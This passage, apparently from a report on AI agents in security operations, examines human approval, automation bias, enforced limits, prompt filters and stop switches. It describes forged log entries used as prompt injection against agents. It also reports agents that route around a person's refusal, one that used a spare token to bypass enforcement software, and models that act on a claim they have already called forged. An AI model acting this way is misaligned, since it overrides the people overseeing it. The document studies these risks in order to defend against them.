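| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence level, with the reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Beginners tended to trust the written reasoning too readily. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report separate results for cases where the recommendation was wrong.

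### Why practitioners worry about over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the related term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about language models, which all of them had used. They included seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three "red teamers", who test defences by attacking them. The video interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses, drew an ideal workflow and argued against their own design. They then rated five risks that the researchers had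 chosen: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of private data and over-reliance.

Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Participants blamed people more than the models. They thought junior analysts trust suggestions more than senior analysts do, tired or hurried analysts use them as a shortcut, and people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One SOC manager expected analysts to skip a review once because the model usually works, then skip it "again and again". A few participants admitted they don't always check a model's output.

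Most participants wanted a person to verify the output before it takes effect. Some proposed that two people approve each new playbook, or that a second model check the first one's work for mistakes. Others suggested clearer company rules, regular training, and giving the model more information about the company's systems. Many wanted the model to show its reasoning and sources, but one engineer warned that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Many of the technical proposals weren't in use. For example, nearly everyone mentioned having the model retrieve company documents before it answers, but only one participant reported doing it.

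A majority of participants also wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would probably reduce missed attacks at first, but it would also send approvers more requests, and participants had named heavy workloads as a cause of over-reliance.

The study records practitioners' beliefs and does not measure how often they make mistakes. Most participants worked in Western Europe. The researchers acknowledge that presenting a list of risks may have made those risks seem more important. German public bodies and the company nicos AG funded the study.

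### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's randomised trial of its phishing triage agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and could read its reasons. A third got the emails sorted so that those the agent had classified as malicious came first, but didn't know that AI was involved.

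The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. He reversed two verdicts in each analyst's queue, labelling one attack harmless and one harmless email malicious, and attached a believable reason to each. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked without AI.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
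| Attack wrongly labelled harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless email wrongly labelled malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless email correctly labelled | 35% | 14% |
| Attack correctly labelled | 18% | 12% |

The false reassurance made analysts far more likely to miss an attack. The differences in the second and fourth rows are small enough to be chance. The advice helped in the third row, where analysts raised fewer false alarms when the agent correctly called an email harmless. Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right, so trusting those verdicts wasn't unreasonable.

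The trial's results don't fully support Bono's conclusion that companies gain little from having people review the emails the agent considers harmless, which Microsoft's product closes automatically. If the agent mislabelled 100 attacks as harmless, automatic closing would miss all 100. At the rates in the trial, reviewers who saw the agent's verdict would miss 46, and reviewers who judged the emails without it would miss 17. A company that can recheck only a sample of closed alerts should therefore probably hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided.

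The trial also gives a rough value for c, since analysts rejected 46% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, the kind of mistake that could lead to a wrong containment. In the earlier server example, waiting for approval lost 1,800 hours and perfect approval saved 4,000. Approvers who caught 46% of the mistakes would save 1,840 hours, a net gain of only 40. The value is rough because the analysts judged emails rather than whether to isolate a server, and each saw only one mistake of each kind.

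Microsoft's claim of 77% higher accuracy appears to come from this trial. It refers to a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The score rose from 0.53 to 0.93 when the agent closed the emails it considered harmless. The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so the 77% doesn't measure how well people correct it.

People can also ignore good advice. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave AI assistants to 58 people who weren't professional analysts, 34 of whom judged emails and 24 network traffic. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the assistant's right one in 28 cases, switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one in 8, and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14. In the email task, they were more likely to follow advice that sounded certain, even when it was wrong. The study used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now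 old models, but how people respond to a confident tone may have changed less.

Experience may make people more careful, but the evidence comes from outside security. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with easy identification tasks in which about 8% of West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice, compared with 18% of the general public. Both rates are far below the 46% in Microsoft's trial, perhaps because people can check easy answers themselves. An analyst has fewer clues for judging a skilfully disguised phishing email.

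### How often people approve agents' requests

The best current data on approval comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve dangerous ones.

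Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous actions, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If approvers in the server example caught only 13.6% of mistakes, approval would save about 540 hours but take 1,800.

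Anthropic has an interest in this result because it offers an automated check as the alternative to manual approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them. Microsoft's analysts caught a much larger share of errors, possibly because judging the emails was their whole task and not an interruption to other work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and many of the actions security agents take are changes of this kind.

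In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have trouble rechecking an approval later.

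Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that knowledge causes carelessness, but it gives little support to the awareness training that some SOC practitioners proposed.

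### What 300 requests a day do to an approver

Suppose a company's security agents make 300 requests a day, and an analyst needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take ten hours. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the analyst can check 240, so the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 300, a full day's requests, after five days. To keep up, the analyst could spend no more than 96 seconds on each request, or 24 seconds if other work leaves only two hours a day for approvals.

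A volume of 300 escalations a day is plausible. At AIDA's escalation rate of 18.4%, about 1,600 alerts a day would produce that many, and Elastic handles tens of thousands of alerts a month.

A second analyst would be enough to handle the daily total of requests but might not prevent delays during an attack. Suppose that during an intrusion the agent asks for approval to isolate 30 machines, all within a few minutes. One approver spending two minutes on each request would have decided 14 of them after 28 minutes, when an intruder moving at the average speed CrowdStrike reports would be about to reach another system. The last request would wait an hour. At 24 seconds each, the approver could finish all 30 in 12 minutes but would have little time to notice that one of the machines is the payroll server.

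Hurrying may also make the mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. In about 7% of 560 assessments, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't change that share, but it appeared to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with Microsoft's 46%.

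In the KTH cyber range, human defenders delayed the attacker less than automated defenders did but kept the total cost lower, so the two can't be compared on delay alone. However, the human defenders had no queue of 300 requests.

### Whether fewer and better requests help

Supporters of human approval can reply that these results show that asking too often is harmful. They would reserve approval for actions that could do serious damage, assign each request a named approver and a deputy, and have someone recheck a sample of the decisions. The evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

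Asking for approval less often should help, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. But even early in a session they refused only about 17%, so reducing the number of requests isn't enough by itself.

Asking people to approve larger decisions may help more. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject many because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger. A security agent could likewise ask once for approval to isolate 30 listed laptops for an hour. The approver could then take ten minutes to check the whole list and remove the payroll server if it appears there.

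A company can also let an agent act without asking for approval inside a safe boundary. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. This depends on setting up the boundary correctly. If an agent is allowed to isolate any machine in the "laptops" group without asking, and somebody has put a server in that group by mistake, the agent can isolate the server without anyone approving it.

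Some evidence suggests that better information helps people review an agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. For a sign-in policy, an agent could show the old and new rules side by side and list the people who would lose access. Rajhans's results also suggest that how information is presented matters, but neither study measured how many wrong changes to live systems approvers caught.

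The case for named approvers is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which fits the practitioners' view that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with AI. But a developer who runs a coding agent is usually the obvious person to answer for its actions, and most of the developers surveyed still approved some actions without looking closely. Naming an approver at least ensures that a request reaches somebody, which matters during an attack.

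None of these studies tested whether rechecking samples improves approval, but the arithmetic suggests that small samples find mistakes slowly. If an approver wrongly allows 3 of 300 requests a day and a colleague rechecks 15 of the 300 at random, the colleague will come across a wrong approval about once a week. Checking all the high-impact approvals and a sample of the rest would find serious mistakes sooner. A company could also copy Anthropic's test and occasionally insert a wrong request that the system can't carry out. The company could then measure how many its own approvers catch, instead of relying on figures from coding or email.

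Even a correct refusal may not stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent continue another way. A security agent that can't get approval to disable an account might instead remove the account from all its groups. A refusal protects the employee's access only if the agent can't get the same result through an action that needs no approval.

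## Limits enforced outside the model

A company can tell an agent in its prompt never to disable an emergency account, and the agent will usually obey. If the company also runs the agent under an identity that has no permission to disable the account, the identity provider will reject the request even when the agent disobeys.

### Why an instruction is weaker

A model reads its instructions as text, alongside log entries, tickets and anything else outsiders have written, so a forged note can lead it to break a rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies. It advises companies to use them for guidance and to enforce any sufficiently precise rule with ordinary software. Software can enforce "Never disable an account in the Emergency group" as written, but it can enforce "Don't isolate a machine the business needs" only after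 somebody lists those machines.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models carried out an action after stating that the claim behind it was forged. In a re-run with full logs, the statement and the action appeared in the same response in 25 of 509 executions, or about 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act once they had detected the forgery. No defence written into the prompt worked on every model in the study, so a company that relies on one has to retest it whenever the model changes.

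Ordinary software between the model and the live system enforces the limits. The model sends it requests in a set format, and it passes on only those the rules allow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states as a theorem that nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action, provided that this software applies the rules correctly, contains no language model and checks every request. The last condition fails if an agent finds a spare token, as the one at PocketOS did, and uses it to bypass the software.

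The theorem doesn't guarantee that a permitted action is the right one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the related point that enforcement is only as good as the policy somebody supplies.

Enforcement also has drawbacks. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns written instructions into enforceable rules and blocks every action if the checking software fails. That is sensible for an agent that deletes accounts, but an agent whose job is to contain attacks could not stop an intruder during such a failure, so an analyst has to be able to act by hand. In the paper's field tests, strict rules also got in the way of useful work. But in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), checks before each action helped agents complete more tasks, because they blocked mistakes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible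 to finish.

### A closed list and a check on each target

A closed action list stops a model from running a command that nobody foresaw. Koutidis and colleagues built one into a SIEM and tested it with a fairly small open model on a single computer. The model reads an incident, picks one of six actions and names a target. It can block an internet address, stop a running program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a template that engineers have written.

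A separate program, the manager, confirms that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, such as a valid internet address. It then inserts the target into a ready-made command for Windows, macOS or Linux, and checks that the result uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could add a second command. A small program on the endpoint can then run the command.

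The researchers staged three kinds of attack against a working version.

| Staged attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | What the model proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 26 | 36 | Block the attacker's address: right action, right target |
| Opening a remote command line | 14 | 1 | Stop a program: right action, wrong target |
| Misusing a valid account | 14 | 4 | Block an address: wrong action |

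The 54 alerts produced 41 proposals, and each took between 19 and 58 seconds. Every action needed approval, so the manager sent none of them to a machine. The test therefore shows what the model would have done, but not how the commands would have worked on a live system. Of the 41 proposals, 36 (88%) were correct, but this isn't a general accuracy rate because all 36 came from one staged attack and apparently blocked the same address. The model handled one of the three kinds of attack correctly.

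To stop a program, the manager needs its process ID. The log contained the right ID, but the model took the target from another field of the alert. Koutidis and colleagues report that the manager rejects a target in the wrong format and would not have sent this command. If the other field had held a number in the right format, the command would have passed the check and the endpoint could have stopped a healthy program. A stronger check would look up which program has that ID on the endpoint and compare it with the alert.

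In the third attack, the intruder was signing in with a valid account, and the right response was to disable that account. The model instead chose to block the intruder's address, the most prominent item in the log. The manager would have allowed this because blocking is on the list and the address was valid. The intruder could then have signed in again from another address. Koutidis and colleagues count the error as contained because the model could choose only from vetted actions. This restriction limits the damage the action can do but does not stop the attack.

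A list also can't add an action that the model doesn't propose. The 14 alerts about the remote command line led to a single proposal. The manager groups related alerts into incidents, so one proposal might have been enough if it had named the right program.

The choice of actions on the list matters as much as their number. This list includes deleting a file, although quarantine stops a malicious file just as well and an administrator can undo the quarantine. A company that copied the design could leave out deletion and lose very little.

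### What a filter adds

Koutidis and colleagues also filter the model's input and output. Before a log entry reaches the model, a separate model call checks whether the entry only describes an attack or contains instructions for the model. Another call checks the model's answer for personal data and details of the company's network.

The test used 200 hostile entries and 1,000 harmless log lines. Without the filter, the model recognised 50 of the hostile entries (25.0%). With it, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one harmless line. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because text that passes the filter goes through three model calls in a row. At that speed, if an attack raised 100 alerts, one computer handling them one at a time, with one request each, would take almost 24 minutes. Faster hardware would shorten that.

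To save time, the researchers tried screening entries first with a small model, which cut the median time to 0.18 seconds but lowered detection to 58.0%. They also tried a set of fixed rules that looked for disguises, such as encoded text or letters from another alphabet, and caught all 50 disguised entries without calling a model. When placed in front of the full filter, the rules raised detection to 95.0% and left the median time almost unchanged.

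The 94.5% figure probably overstates the protection against a capable attacker. The hostile entries came from three public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do things its developers forbid. Forged clearances and false diagnoses, which worked best in the experiments by Pandey and Bhujang and by Pasquini and colleagues, look much more like ordinary log text than jailbreaks do. The filter also checks each request separately, so an attacker might get past it by spreading a message over several lines.

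When the filter blocks an entry that contains hostile text, the model that triages alerts never receives it. An intruder could therefore keep the agent from examining a real attack by adding an obvious injection to the attack's record. A company can close this gap by sending every blocked entry to an analyst.

### Protected accounts and machines

A list of protected accounts and machines stops the agent from acting on those where a mistake would do the most damage, such as emergency accounts or the payment server. The company can leave everything on the list outside the agent's permissions or have the checking software refuse any request that names a listed account or machine.

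A list like this misses anything nobody recorded, such as the yearly payroll account. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of enforceable rules for agents' tools, warns that a policy can be incomplete even if a computer can execute its rules. It recommends having other people write test cases, and deliberately changing rules to check whether the tests detect the changes.

A list of machines the agent may isolate is safer than a list of excluded machines when someone forgets to update it. If the agent may isolate only machines in a group called "Agent may isolate", it cannot isolate a new server that nobody has classified. It will also fail to isolate some machines that it should, but analysts can still do that themselves.

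The rules also have to cover other ways to get the same result, such as removing an account from its groups instead of disabling it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* argues that an agent shouldn't look for another way unnoticed after a refusal. Alerting an analyst when a similar request follows a refused one would help.

If an intruder takes over an account that the agent isn't allowed to disable, the agent can't shut them out, so the company needs a person on call who can disable it.

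### Caps on number and rate

A cap limits how far a repeated mistake spreads. Koutidis and colleagues limit how many commands the manager handles in one cycle and make it wait before repeating an action for the same rule and target. These limits also reduce the harm from an attacker who floods the system with alerts.

A cap on the number of changes an agent can make does not prevent a single disastrous one, such as isolating the payment server, because it counts as only one change. The cap also has to count effects rather than requests, because one request to disable a group may lock out 400 people, and one change to a sign-in policy may affect everybody. Five agents with a cap of 20 changes each can make 100 changes unless they share one cap.

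A cap on how many machines the agent may isolate can do harm during an attack. If 30 machines are infected and the cap is 20, ten stay connected until an analyst raises it. An intruder who knows about the cap could use it up by first setting off alerts on unimportant machines. The system should therefore alert an analyst well before the agent reaches this cap. If the agent reaches a cap on account cleanup, it can wait until the next day.

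### Trial runs and staged rollout

A trial run without enforcement, such as one in Entra's report-only mode, would show if a sign-in policy locks out every administrator, but it can't detect effects that depend on something absent from the trial, such as a yearly payroll job.

Staged rollout would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty rule on the first few machines, because the rule crashed machines immediately. It works less well for faults that appear slowly or only on unusual machines, so the first group should include some old and unusual ones. Ordinary monitoring software, not the agent that made the change, should determine whether those machines are healthy.

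Updating in stages also takes time. If a company patches its machines in four groups, one day apart, the last group gets the update 72 hours after the first. Most attacks CrowdStrike observed on newly published flaws came sooner. Machines that face the internet may therefore belong in an early group, even though a failed update there causes more trouble.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes that each level of autonomy have its own permitted tools, checks, limits, rollout steps and rollback duties. The survey finds fairly strong published evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations. Most of the evidence for staged rollout comes from conventional software, where it is long-established practice.

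### Disabling before deleting

Disabling an account first makes a mistake reversible, but a job still fails if its account is off on the day it runs.

The order of the steps needs enforcing, because an agent whose identity can delete accounts may skip the first one. The permission to delete should therefore belong to somebody or something else. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief at KloudStax, recommends a similar split for agents that manage infrastructure. The agents may propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as an engineer's change.

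The waiting period in between protects only those who notice in time.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four allied countries, describes a hypothetical case in which a company gives a patching agent broad permission to write files. A malicious employee asks the agent to install a security update on all endpoints and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

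If the agent can't write to the logs, a request to delete them fails and the evidence survives. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend this restriction, and also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs. Protecting a log doesn't prevent the wrong action it records, and the log helps only if somebody reads it.

The system that receives a request should also write the record of it. If an agent asks Entra to disable an account, Entra's log shows what happened, whereas the agent's report shows only what the agent reported doing. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating the agent's report as a claim. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the record should also show which version of the rules allowed the action, what information the decision was based on and who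 approved it.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate breaches they learn about late. TechRadar's columnist notes that OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened. A company that keeps logs for 90 days, which he calls typical, would have had six days left to save the evidence.

### A stop switch

A stop switch can only prevent damage that hasn't happened yet. One could have saved many of Atlassian's customer sites, but the PocketOS deletion happened too fast for anyone to stop it.

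A shutdown switch has to take away the agent's access. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools. Isolating the computer it runs on may not be enough either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that an agent may reach many connected services. They called for more work on revoking credentials and on containing agents by withdrawing their permissions.

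Stopping a patching agent means disabling its identity, cancelling the tokens it already holds and clearing any updates still waiting in the device management software. If a company forgets the last step, laptops will keep installing a faulty update after the agent has stopped. The company can find such gaps with what Homeland Security News Wire calls a stand-down drill, in which it orders the agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer reach anything. The drill should cover agents working together, because one may continue a task that another began.

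Software can also trigger the switch that stops the agent, for example when the help desk re-enables several accounts in a short time. This is faster than waiting for someone to notice a pattern, but an intruder who can fake the signal can turn off the company's defences.

### Cleaning up 800 accounts

A hypothetical case shows how these limits work together. A company has 12,000 accounts, and its identity cleanup agent flags 800 with no recorded sign-in for 120 days. Of these, 760 are unused and 40 are still needed. Without limits, the agent would delete all 800 within minutes, including the emergency accounts that administrators would need to repair the damage.

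The first limit excludes ten of the 40 needed accounts. These are emergency accounts or service accounts with a recorded owner, and the agent has no permission to change them. That leaves 790 accounts, 30 of which are needed.

The agent may disable 20 accounts a day, in random order, so the work takes 40 days. Twenty of the 30 mistakes have a common cause: employees use these accounts every day through an old application that doesn't send its sign-in records to the identity provider. On average, the agent disables one of these accounts every two days, and its owner phones the help desk. A rule pauses the agent when the help desk has re-enabled two accounts in a week, which happens on about the fourth day. By then the agent has disabled 80 accounts, about three of them wrongly. Staff find the missing records and take the other 18 accounts used through the old application off the list.

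If the agent had worked through one application at a time instead of in random order, and had reached the old application last, nobody would have complained until the final days, and all 20 employees would have lost access almost together.

Seven more of the needed accounts belong to people on long leave or to jobs that run a few times a year. Their owners notice during the 90-day wait before deletion, and the help desk restores the accounts with their group memberships intact.

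The last three accounts run yearly jobs that nobody wrote down, and 90 days isn't long enough to reveal them. The agent can't delete accounts, so an identity administrator decides whether to delete them. She finds no matching employees and keeps the accounts disabled for 13 months. The jobs still fail when they are due, but she can re-enable the accounts and rerun the jobs.

| Needed accounts | Number | Without limits | With limits |
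|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency and recorded service accounts | 10 | Deleted | Unchanged |
| In daily use through the old application | 20 | Deleted | 2 disabled briefly, 18 left alone |
| In use a few times a year | 7 | Deleted | Disabled, then restored on request |
| Yearly jobs that nobody recorded | 3 | Deleted | Disabled; each job fails once and runs late |

The limits reduce 40 permanent deletions to 12 temporary interruptions, but they don't make the agent more accurate. The result still depends on the help desk answering and an administrator checking before deleting.

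The cap keeps each unused account open about 20 days longer on average than disabling all 760 on the first day would, or roughly 15,000 extra account-days in total. All of them had already been idle for at least 120 days, so the delay adds at most about a sixth to the time they were needlessly open. If intruders take over one idle account in 1,000 each year, the chance of a takeover because of the delay is about 4%. If they take over one in 100, the chance is about one in three, and the company should disable the accounts faster.

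It can do so without dropping the cap. Suppose 60 of the unused accounts have administrator rights. The agent could handle them in the first three days, with a person checking each one, since a mistake with one of them would also do more harm. If the first 100 accounts produce few complaints and staff have fixed the causes, the company could raise the cap to 50 a day and finish in about 19 days. An account that shows signs of a break-in should go to the SOC instead of waiting in this queue.

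### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026) is the official guidance that applies most directly to companies using security agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and counterpart agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies that build, sell or run agents.

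ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend nearly all the limits in the 800-account example in some form. They want lists of forbidden actions, phased rollout, limits that interrupt long-running tasks, ways to roll back changes, and human approval before an agent deletes critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should always decide when approval is needed. The guidance relies on invented scenarios and doesn't report tests of the controls. It also gives no figures, so a company has to work out for itself whether 20 accounts a day is a sensible cap.

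Some of the advice still relies on a model to enforce limits, for example by having a second agent check each new task against policy. That may catch ordinary mistakes, but one forged note could mislead both agents.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is more workable if it means that companies should start with low-risk tasks and add others slowly, which is close to what the guidance recommends in its conclusion. Read literally, it excludes an agent that isolates servers or disables administrators' accounts, and arguably one that closes alerts on its own. That would make much of the rest of the document unnecessary, since it explains how to control agents that take high-impact actions.

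A second document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), has a narrower audience. Published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, it sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The joint guidance had appeared more than five months before *Key Practices*, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the later document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents.

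The October practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them. The definition therefore doesn't cover a triage agent that closes an alert because of a forged log entry, but it probably covers a cleanup agent that gets round a refusal by using a token it happens to find. A company that runs security agents has to prepare for both.

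NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give an agent clear instructions and also to limit its access and network connections by technical means. Operators should expect capable agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes, and should build ways to stop an agent quickly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' later practices call for shutdown rules that also apply when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting an agent, operators should check that the logs, network limits and stop mechanism work.

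Mitiga's executive complains in TechRadar that the document overlooks the victims. He says that none of the outside organisations affected by laboratories' agents this year was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but omits identity records such as tokens and service accounts. He has an interest in selling security services, but the second objection matters for identity cleanup because the agent does almost all of that work in the identity provider.

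MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and write related guidance on autonomous agents. CISA has called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A SOC that waits for approval before every isolation will struggle to do this. The May guidance, however, calls for a person to approve high-impact actions first. A SOC can follow both for an employee's laptop, which software can isolate at once and an analyst can release within minutes, but the two conflict over the payment server.
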